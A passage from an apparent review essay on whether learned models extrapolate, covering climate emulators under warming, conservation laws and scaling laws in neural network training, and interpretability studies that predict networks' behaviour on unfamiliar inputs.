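A network trained on a mixture of old and new simulations reproduced SHiELD's response to the 4 °C warming with a global root-mean-square difference of only 0.22 °C. It also reproduced the gradual response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. It needed 90 simulated years of training data, compared with about 132 and 120 for the two older versions. An otherwise identical network trained without the new simulations did worse, so the improvement came largely from the data. However, the new simulations covered up to 5 °C of warming, so the 4 °C test now lay within the range of the training data. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the stratosphere suddenly dried out in year 506 for unexplained reasons, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years.

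### The choice of training scenarios

Emulators that map emissions to climate depend just as heavily on the variety of their training data. Many learn from simulations of future scenarios, so testing them on another scenario may not test extrapolation. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026), Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues therefore trained three networks to predict climate using only simulations of 1850 to 2014. They tested the networks on 2015 to 2023 and on two scenarios to 2100, one with strong cuts in emissions and one with very high emissions.

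Under the high-emissions scenario, rainfall errors were 3.5 to 8.4 per cent higher than on held-out historical data. Temperature errors fell by 3 to 5 per cent for the two simpler networks but rose by 6 to 8 per cent for ClimaX, a larger network that had already been trained on many climate simulations. ClimaX's errors were still the lowest of the three.

These changes are small partly because the networks were already inaccurate on familiar data. Agana Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' error scores on that data were between 0.8 and 1.1, while the best emulators score 0.2 to 0.3. The largest rise in rainfall error, from 0.793 to 0.860, is 8.4 per cent. The same absolute rise would increase the error of an emulator that scored 0.25 by 27 per cent. The experiment gives some evidence that rainfall is harder to extrapolate than temperature, but little evidence of how a good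 emulator would perform.

Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, asked which scenarios a network should train on. In the usual ones, greenhouse gases and aerosols change along similar paths, so a network may fail to learn their separate effects. The team designed a training scenario by repeating four steps:

1. Train a network on one emissions path and the warming that a simple climate model computes from it.
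2. Measure the network's errors on a set of target scenarios.
3. Calculate how those errors would change if each year's training emissions were slightly different.
4. Adjust the emissions to reduce the errors.

A network trained on one path designed in this way predicted global temperature better than a network trained on six standard scenarios. The team then ran a more complex climate model, which had played no part in the design, on the same kind of path, and the resulting emulator again did better than one trained on the standard scenarios. Some comparisons favoured the new method because they used scenarios that had also guided the design, but the team held other scenarios back for testing. The emulator predicted only average temperatures for the globe or for bands of latitude, so the result may not carry over to local rainfall.

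### Leaving the unfamiliar part to physics

Researchers can use physical equations to handle new conditions instead of adding training data. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a version of ACE that had no carbon dioxide input and was trained on simulations with greenhouse gases fixed at their 2010 levels. At every six-hour step, a conventional radiation code calculated how much a different carbon dioxide concentration would heat or cool each layer of air, and the team adjusted the network's temperatures to match. They ran 96 month-long simulations at each concentration, from half to eight times the 2010 level, and compared the results with the physics-based parent model, EAMv2.

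More carbon dioxide makes the lower atmosphere lose less heat by radiation. Less condensation is then needed to balance that loss, so rainfall drops within about ten days, before the sea has warmed noticeably. The original network got this response wrong. Quadrupling carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere by only about 0.1 °C a day, much less than passing storms do, but it does so everywhere at once, which never happens in ordinary weather. The network used information from the whole globe to calculate the rain at each place. Mahesh and colleagues redesigned it to use only the column of air at that place and its immediate neighbours. Trained on the same data, the redesigned network matched the direction and size of EAMv2's global response.

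Oliver and colleagues recommend building a composite model this way. The radiation code handles the unfamiliar concentration, and the network receives only small local temperature changes that its training data covered. However, the test lasted a month with the sea temperature fixed, and the network did not simulate clouds separately, so the test leaves out slower cloud changes.

NeuralGCM uses equations for the flow but a learned scheme for radiation and clouds. Its developers wrote in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) that they did not expect it to extrapolate beyond its training data, and they found that its simulations drifted when the sea was warmer. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested a later version more thoroughly in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. Because NeuralGCM learns from observed weather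 rather than from a parent model, they compared it with seven physics-based models. The table gives the response per degree of sea warming in 36-year simulations.

| | Warming of air near the surface | Increase in rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, sea 4 °C warmer | 1.05 °C | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, sea 2 °C warmer | 0.97 °C | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, sea 4 °C warmer | 0.75 °C | 4.1% |

In the 4 °C warming test, NeuralGCM warmed the air near the surface by 3.0 °C, compared with 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. This was too little, but far better than ACE2, which cooled the land. NeuralGCM also reproduced the extra warming high above the tropics. Its equations for air flow are probably part of the reason it did better, as Zhang and Merlis had also concluded from a 2 °C test.

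NeuralGCM's largest errors were higher in the atmosphere. It cooled the tropical stratosphere too much and moved the southern jet stream 0.64 degrees of latitude towards the equator per degree of warming, while the physics-based models moved it 0.38 degrees towards the pole. Chen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the excess cooling. In the decades covered by ERA5, the lower atmosphere warmed while rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone cooled the stratosphere. NeuralGCM has no input for either gas, so it probably learned to cool the stratosphere whenever the sea is warmer.

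### Learned models in the climate they know

Learned models often do better than physics-based ones in climates like those they were trained on. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared regional trends from 1981 to 2014 in 37 runs each of ACE2 and NeuralGCM with ERA5 and with dozens of runs of physics-based models. All the models received observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and all reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic. Both learned models got the warming high above the tropics right, whereas the physics-based models overestimated it. Although ACE2 has no equations for the flow, it reproduced the warming at different heights in the middle latitudes better than NeuralGCM.

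The learned models NeuralGCM and ACE2 both underestimated the growth of extreme heat in the American Southwest. The physics-based models missed the drying of the air there and in southern South America, consistent with their broader problems in arid regions. NeuralGCM also missed it in both places, but ACE2 captured the trend in South America and came closest in the Southwest. Rucker and colleagues suggest that the learned models need a better representation of land, including soil moisture.

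They also stress that the test used a familiar climate. Both networks were trained on much of the period, although their results were similar in years they weren't trained on. ACE2 beat NeuralGCM in this test but fails when the sea is 4 °C warmer. This matches the pattern from the Australian trees, where MaxEnt fitted best in the native range and extrapolated worst.

### Using the seasons as a test

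An emulator trained on observations has no physics-based parent model to provide reference results for a warmer climate. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can check a copy of a climate model with the same diagnostics as the original, but that an emulator that does more than copy a climate model is harder to validate. Climate scientists often avoid emulators, partly because they doubt the emulators' physical grounding and partly because they lack access and expertise. Of the 60 papers that had cited the emulator ACE2 by mid-June 2026, Schmidt and colleagues found only two that used it to produce new knowledge.

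Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose using the seasons as a substitute for climate change. A network trained on winters can be tested on summers, which are unfamiliar to it but well observed. To check whether performance across seasons predicts performance under climate change, they trained up to 200 small networks per region to estimate monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed best across the change of season also performed best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. The link was unreliable where climate change had been weak compared with the seasonal change.

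The team then trained 336 networks to replace the cloud and radiation schemes of a climate model, each on one season in one region. Because summer weather may be harder to predict than winter weather, they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season itself. This relative error grew as the test season became less like the training season, for every design they tried.

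Researchers also compared neural networks with a set of physical formulas for the sunlight and heat reaching the ground. The formulas, which had only 38 adjustable numbers, lost the least accuracy from season to season but were the least accurate in the season used for calibration. A third approach kept the formulas' structure, with separate calculations for clear and cloudy skies and only the relevant inputs for each, but used small neural networks for the calculations. It was more accurate than the formulas in the calibration season and lost less accuracy in other seasons than ordinary networks did.

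Carbon dioxide concentrations differ little between January and July compared with the rise expected this century, so a network could pass every seasonal test and still respond wrongly to the gas.

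## What a mechanistic model of a trained network would be

The climate emulators that performed best in warmer conditions relied on built-in physics, such as equations for air flow or a conventional radiation code. Nobody has such equations for most of what neural networks do, including predicting the next word of a text. To predict how a language model will handle unfamiliar text, a researcher would need a process-based model of the network itself.

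In one sense, a mechanistic model of a trained network already exists, because the network's developers know its weights (the adjustable numbers), its training data, the measure of error that training reduces, and the rule that updates the weights. In the basic rule, gradient descent, a computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate result throughout training, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. They conclude that a theory is hard to develop because networks are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

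Knowing the training rule helps little in predicting the network it produces. The only sure way to apply the rule is to run the training, which for the largest models involves hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of pieces of text, and the result is another network that nobody understands. A useful model would be much smaller than the network, just as the energy-balance equation *N* = *F* − *λ*Δ*T* estimates global warming without simulating individual storms.

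A mechanistic model of a trained network could describe how training turns data into weights, or how the finished weights turn an input into an output. Simon and colleagues propose a theory of training called learning mechanics. Mechanistic interpretability studies the finished weights and tries to find the computations inside the trained network.

### A conservation law for two weights

A very small network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and gives the output *abx* for an input *x*. Suppose the training data consist of one example, in which the input is 1 and the correct output is 20. The error is *e* = *ab* − 20, and training reduces the squared error ½*e*². Any two weights with a product of 20 fit this example perfectly, so the data don't determine whether the network ends with 5 and 4, 10 and 2, or some other pair.

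The update rule does. If training is continuous, meaning that the steps are infinitely small, the weights change at the rates

d*a*/d*t* = −*be* and d*b*/d*t* = −*ae*

The rate of change of *a*² is 2*a* × d*a*/d*t*, which is −2*abe*. The rate of change of *b*² is 2*b* × d*b*/d*t*, which is also −2*abe*, so *a*² − *b*² never changes. If training starts with *a* at 3 and *b* at 0, the difference stays at 9, and we can find the final weights without following their path. They must be 5 and 4, because 5 × 4 is 20 and 25 − 16 is 9. (The pair −5 and −4 also fits, but *a* can't change sign, since *a*² never drops below 9.)

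Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) use the same small network as their first example in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, and they look only for laws that hold whatever the training data. This law holds for any data because additional examples change only a factor that both rates share. It comes from a symmetry, since doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves every output the same. Stanford AI Lab's *neural mechanics* explains this link between symmetries and conservation laws for networks in general. Noether's theorem makes a similar link in physics, between symmetries and conserved quantities such as energy.

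Real training takes steps of a finite size *η*, so *a* becomes *a* − *ηbe* and *b* becomes *b* − *ηae*. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (*a*² − *b*²) = (1 − *η*²*e*²) × old (*a*² − *b*²)

which is the rule that Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, derives for a network of this kind. With a step size of 0.01, the first step leaves *a* at 3 and moves *b* to 0.6, and the difference of squares falls from 9 to 8.64. The table shows where training ends.

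| Training | Final *a*² − *b*² | Final *a* | Final *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Step size 0.001 | 8.87 | 4.99 | 4.01 |
| Step size 0.01 | 7.65 | 4.92 | 4.07 |

Finite steps break the law in a way that theorists can calculate. They pull the two weights closer together in size. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that in shallow linear networks the imbalance between the weights ends up smaller than under continuous training but never vanishes.

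Some larger networks have conserved quantities too. Tran and colleagues found them in attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, and in SwiGLU layers, which many current language models use. They proved that two other common types of layer, GELU and SiLU, have none. When they trained language and image models, the conserved quantities drifted in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the step size, in line with a limit that Marcotte and colleagues (2025) had derived in *Transformative or Conservative?*. The proofs cover single components and don't extend easily to whole networks, which have many layers with rescaling in between.

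The Stanford researchers also derived how the conserved quantities should drift under more realistic training, which uses random batches of data and shrinks the weights slightly at each step. They checked their predictions on VGG-16, an image-recognition network. The individual weights moved erratically, but the combinations covered by their equations followed the calculated curves almost exactly.

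Knowing a conserved quantity may still tell us little of interest. Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internals of networks, argues in a blog post, *PSA*, that these quantities are mostly boring. In physics, a gas with a lot of energy behaves differently from a gas with little. But a network with weights of 5 and 4 multiplies its input by 20, and so does one with weights of 10 and 2, so knowing which pair training reached does not help predict any output.

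The difference does affect training. Near a perfect solution of the two-weight problem, gradient descent settles only if the step size is less than 2/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 0.049 for weights of 5 and 4 but 0.019 for weights of 10 and 2. With steps of 0.03, training can settle at the first pair but not at the second. So the law is useful for predicting whether a training run will succeed, but much less useful for predicting what the trained network will do.

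### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues present five lines of evidence that a broader theory is forming. The first is that theorists can solve some simplified networks completely. The two-weight network belongs to a family called deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved the training of such networks under special starting conditions and showed that they learn stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

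Theorists can also study infinitely wide networks, in which the behaviour of single neurons averages out. The ideal gas law similarly assumes an infinite number of molecules, yet it works for the air in a tyre. Depending on how the starting weights and outputs are scaled, an infinitely wide network either fits the data with almost no change in its weights (lazy training) or reshapes its internal layers to suit the data (rich training). Researchers produced both by training a network of 200 neurons on data from a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons grew and lined up with those three. When they multiplied it by 30, the error fell but the neurons hardly moved.

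The third line of evidence is that some measured quantities follow simple patterns. One is sharpness, which is how strongly the error curves upwards in the direction where it curves most. For a solved two-weight network, it equals *a*² + *b*². In typical networks that train on all their data at every step, sharpness rises to about 2/*η* and then hovers there. The same limit decides whether the two-weight network can settle. Theorists can explain why sharpness stops rising at that value, but they can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

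The fourth line concerns hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the step size and the width of the layers. Maximal update parameterisation (µP), a theory of how step sizes and starting weights should change with width, lets developers find good settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon compared this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how the strength of materials changes with size.

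Networks with different designs often arrive at similar results. Image generators built on different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, although recent work shows that this finding depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. If many designs lead to the same result, a theory may not need the details of each one.

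### Averages, physics and biology

Classical learning theory mostly sought worst-case guarantees, and for large networks these were too weak to explain how well the networks perform. Learning mechanics aims to accurately predict aggregate quantities, such as the average error over many inputs or the total size of a layer's weights. Physicists do the same when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

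This aim limits how useful the theory could be under no-analog conditions. An average error usually describes inputs like those in the training data. It can be accurate even if the network fails badly on a rare or unfamiliar kind of input. Similarly, a good average score across 108 tree species did not show whether the model of any one species could be trusted.

Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability as its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as its psychology. Learning mechanics would be mathematical and would cover quantities such as error, sharpness and step size. Mechanistic interpretability is mostly qualitative so far and deals with meaning, for instance by finding the part of a network that responds to a particular concept. In the Imbue interview, Simon said that thought would be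 hard to explain from quantum physics alone, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics.

Simon and colleagues expect interpretability and the theory of training to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal values, or that only a small part of the network is active for any one input. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find mechanisms that theorists can try to derive. Simon and colleagues also compare a theory of training to evolutionary theory, which explains how an organism came to have its organs.

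### Replies to the doubters

Researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one, and many have given up. Simon and colleagues answer that the large networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and quick to repeat, and that most sciences took decades to develop. Other critics think the networks that theorists understand are too simple to help explain large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but they think theories of single parts are already useful, and they give µP as an example.

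Simon and colleagues partly accept another objection, that only a model's overall behaviour matters and a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture it. They reply that researchers need to study every level, with interpretability linking the lowest to the highest.

AI systems might work out a theory of deep learning before people do, though Simon and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that AI working alone would suddenly solve it. They also argued that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. That need would remain even if AI systems found the theory first.

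### Scaling laws as fitted regularities

The law for *a*² − *b*² follows from the update rule by algebra. The regularity with the greatest practical influence has no such derivation. Scaling laws relate a model's error on new text to its number of weights, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and found that the error falls along a power law. For model size, in simplified form,

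error ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

where *N* is the number of weights. Ten times as many weights multiply the error by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, which is a cut of 16 per cent. The exponent comes from fitting a line to the results, in the way that a modeller fits a response curve to sightings of a species.

Kaplan and colleagues used their fits to work out how to divide additional computation between model size and training data. The computation that training requires is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. For ten times the computation, their recipe called for 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as much data. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out later that year, had 175 billion, so anyone who applied the recipe at that scale was extrapolating by a factor of more than 100.

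In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that weights and data should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The two recipes differ more as compute increases. With a thousand times the compute, the number of weights would grow 155 times under the earlier recipe and 32 times under the revised one.

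DeepMind tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Its earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, with roughly the same amount of computation. Chinchilla did better on almost all the benchmarks.

Much of the difference between the recipes may have come from how Kaplan's team counted a model's weights. Pearce and Song argued in 2024 that the team had left out the table that turns words into numbers. That table holds a large share of a small model's weights but a tiny share of a large one's, so omitting it distorted the trend among small models. A theory that derived the exponent from known properties of the network would have exposed the error, just as the logarithmic law for carbon dioxide would expose the error of fitting a straight line to the historical forcing.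 With only a fitted curve, researchers had to train larger models to discover the mistake.

Scaling laws still hold within a given family of networks, and developers use them to plan training. The 2022 recipe gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but a developer who expects to run a model very often may prefer to train a smaller one on more data, because it costs less to run. According to Simon and colleagues, as of April 2026 nobody could explain why the error follows a power law or reliably predict its exponents from the data and the network's design. The exponents may also depend on the design and training method, so a developer who changes either cannot assume the old fit applies.

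Scaling laws are still worth taking seriously, even though they are regularities in observations. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler's laws of planetary motion began the same way, and physicists later derived them from deeper principles. If someone could do the same for scaling laws, the derivation would also show where they stop holding.

### What the critics doubt

*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the case for learning mechanics, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It argues that theorists have mostly explained things that experimenters had already found, and that engineers could have found the main practical result, the method of scaling hyperparameters, by experiment or with very simple models. It also reports that engineers who work on deep learning told its author that academic theory had not helped them with large language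 models.

Simon's account in the Imbue interview differs. Simon said that developers used µP a great deal around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it has since become part of how people think about enlarging models. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Simon also said that large AI companies have teams who measure how each setting should change with every other, and that a theorist can often explain an exponent after these teams have found it. The theory has therefore helped in practice, but it is hard to say how much the engineers would have missed without it.

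The post's second objection is harder to answer. Learning mechanics does not aim to find the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to inspect that network. Simon and colleagues don't dispute this, and they leave questions of meaning to interpretability. The post's author thinks this makes their title too ambitious, since a theory that omits what networks learn covers only part of deep learning.

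A commenter on the post drew a different lesson from the same record. If a sophisticated theory of training is of so little use to the makers of the most advanced models, the commenter argued, then the complexity probably lies in the data. The no-free-lunch theorem supports part of this argument. It shows that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a network that copes well with new text must be exploiting some structure that its training text shares with the new text. Researchers know parts of that structure, such as the regular way a word's frequency falls with its rank, but they have no general theory of it. The commenter observed that nobody can yet calculate from first principles how similar two tasks are, even when the similarity is obvious, as it is between writing code in Ruby and in Python.

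The post's author replied that the theorem applies equally to the learner. A rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the network's own tendencies must matter too. The author also asked why a theory of data should succeed if the theory of training had failed. Simon and colleagues want both theories and list a description of natural data among their open problems.

The conservation law shows why the gap matters. It holds for any training data, however unusual, so it contains no information about what the network learned from them.

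### Physics in the rule, history in the weights

The parts of this theory that most resemble the carbon dioxide calculation are those that follow from the update rule and the network's design. Theorists can derive the behaviour of *a*² − *b*² without knowing the training data, just as spectroscopists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation without knowing anything about a future climate. Both results have corrections of known size and limits that follow from the derivation. The conservation law breaks down when steps are large or the design lacks the symmetry. The rules for transferring step sizes from small networks to large ones come close to this standard, but their derivation assumes very wide networks, and theorists don't fully understand why they work so well at ordinary widths.

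Scaling laws are more like the fitted parameters in a climate model's cloud formula. They fit well in the range where developers have trained models, but nothing yet guarantees that they hold outside it.

What a particular network has learned is closer to the range of a species, which depends on history as well as physiology. Nobody could deduce from the hartebeest's heat balance that hunters had wiped it out in North Africa. Similarly, the climate emulator ACE2 confused the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature because of its training data, and researchers largely corrected this by changing the data, not the update rule.

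Unlike biologists, who cannot rerun the history of the hartebeest, developers can retrain a network with different data or a different random start and see what changes. Different networks often develop similar internal representations, which Simon and colleagues liken to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species that face the same problem evolve similar solutions. When networks converge in this way, a theory might use the structure of the data to predict what they learn. Otherwise, researchers have to examine the trained weights, as interpretability researchers do when they try to predict a network's behaviour from its internals.

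## Predicting a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from its internals

Interpretability researchers examine a trained network's weights and activations, the intermediate values it computes for a given input. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal.

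A fair test of such understanding would work like the pollen hindcast, in which process-based tree models had to beat correlative ones in an unfamiliar climate. Researchers would work out a network's mechanism from familiar inputs, use it to predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and compare their predictions with those of a method that ignores the mechanism. That method could be as simple as trusting the probability the network gives to its own answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on making interpretability more scientific, warns that an explanation checked only on the data used to produce it can be an illusion. It recommends testing on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but shortcuts should fail.

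### Addition on a circle

The best-understood trained networks do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 positions, 40 + 30 is 11, because the count starts again after 59. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. The networks got every pair right, including those held back from training.

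A network that had memorised a table of answers could not do this. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined a similar network and found that it represents each number as an angle. On a 59-position clock, 40 is at 244° and 30 is at 183°. The angles add up to 427°, which is one full turn plus 67°, the position of 11. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with identities such as

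cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *k* is the angle between neighbouring positions. The right answer gets the highest score, 1. When *k* is 6.1°, the answers on either side score 0.994, so a small error could change the result. The network avoids this by using several circles at once, with a different step angle on each. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied uses steps of 12, 18, 21 and 22 positions. If the four scores are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 4 and no other answer gets more than 1.9.

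Zhong and colleagues named this the "clock" algorithm and found that some networks use a different one, which they called "pizza". These networks average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies in the direction of half the summed angle, so doubling its angle gives the answer. If the two points are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre and gives a weak signal. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and that this extra response is strongest when the points are almost opposite.

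Researchers have since extended these discoveries. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a version of the clock algorithm in transformers that learned modular multiplication. Replacing each number with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition, as on a slide rule. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes wave-based addition in a network that generates images. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer network with wave-shaped weights adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

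Anyone who found the algorithm from the training pairs could have predicted that the network would get the other pairs right. But those other pairs were only mildly unfamiliar, since every number in them had already appeared in training pairs. Researchers could also check all 3,481 pairs in moments, so they didn't need the prediction.

### What a proof costs

Nobody can test a larger network on every input, but a proof could replace such testing because it covers every input in its stated range. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of networks to write such proofs. Their networks had a different task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

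Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full ones. The shortest proofs rely on more of the explanation and check even less. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
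|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third loses much more because a proof must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete, and these allowances compound. If each of 20 steps in a calculation could be off by 10 per cent, the result could be 6.7 times too large in the worst case, although errors in random directions would largely cancel. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated the parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one.

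Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition. Earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves the network's middle layer of neurons, but not how the layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues showed that it does so by estimating the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. From this they proved that the layer's relative error is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. This bound is informative, since only a bound of 1 or more would be uninformative, but it is loose, because the actual error is 0.03 to 0.05. The proof also took more than a year of further work on one of the simplest networks anyone had studied.

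Proofs can also show which of two explanations is better. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained how networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, and supported the explanation by disabling parts of the network. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gave a rival explanation of the same kind of network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to turn the rival explanation and a newer one into proofs of accuracy for 100 networks. The rival explanation yielded no such proof for any of them. The newer one yielded proofs of nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half and nothing for the rest, which identified the networks that nobody yet understood.

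Later work has tried to automate the proofs and apply them to language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers as a list of separate features. The method gave informative bounds for single layers of a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) guarantees a mechanism only for inputs close to one chosen input, and its example of a practical use is a network with 1,218 weights.

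### Networks that differ only on unfamiliar inputs

Networks can fit the same data perfectly and still behave differently on other inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately set up such a case with 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, like "(())", and every invalid string had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore succeed either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts.

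All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. Some networks rejected almost all of these strings, so they were following the nesting rule, while others accepted almost all of them, so they were counting. A few single-layer networks instead judged unfamiliar strings only by their first symbol. They could not have been doing this on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

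Li and colleagues used a network's attention patterns on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. In some networks, at least one attention head (a unit that determines which symbols matter) distinguished the positions where too many parentheses had closed from the rest. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Predictions that used these patterns were better than those based only on training settings, such as the number of layers.

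The same approach worked for language. Li and colleagues trained 79 networks to turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main verb's auxiliary. In a sentence like "the dogs that do wait don't move", only moving the main verb's auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Networks with an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences tended to move the right word in unfamiliar ones.

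But the patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues disabled them by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. In networks whose heads always focused on nesting violations, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected. In networks with a more common type of head, whose focus depended on how the string ended, it made the network follow the nesting rule more often. In the question-forming networks, it had almost no effect.

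Li and colleagues accept this result and argue that prediction is a worthwhile goal in itself, noting that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as the link between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. The forecast relies on a correlation among networks trained in much the same way, where those with a certain attention pattern usually follow a certain rule. Like a species map, it could fail when the conditions behind the correlation change, for example with a new network design or training method. Li and colleagues also knew which two rules to expect, and therefore which patterns to look for, but the first-symbol rule shows that a network can follow a rule nobody expected.

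Their experiments also raise doubts about the usual way of testing for causes. Disabling the attention patterns cut accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The networks may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar data. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that a part is unimportant because disabling it does no harm on familiar inputs.

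### Predicting a language model's mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causes inside a real language model help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, on five tasks: judging whether a price lies between two limits, working out which person a sentence refers to, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. For each task, they made two unfamiliar versions by changing something that should not matter, such as the currency or the wording. On the price task, the model's accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 91 with a different currency and to 80 with typing errors.

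The challenge was to predict which of the model's answers were right. The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Researchers propose the steps that solve the task. For a price, these are comparing it with the upper limit, comparing it with the lower limit, and answering yes if both comparisons succeed.
2. They locate the activations that hold the result of a step. To do this, they copy activations from one prompt's run into another's and check whether the answer changes as the proposed steps imply.
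3. For an unfamiliar prompt, they copy the activations at that location into several prompts the model had answered correctly.
4. If those prompts then produce the answers the steps imply, they predict that the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt is right.

The table gives AUCs (0.5 is chance) for three methods in six of the ten unfamiliar settings. The first column uses the probability the model gave its own answer, and the second uses activations chosen without regard to their causal role. Both columns show the best version of the method in each setting.

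| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Activations without a known role | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| People, other language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, other language | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Facts, new worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
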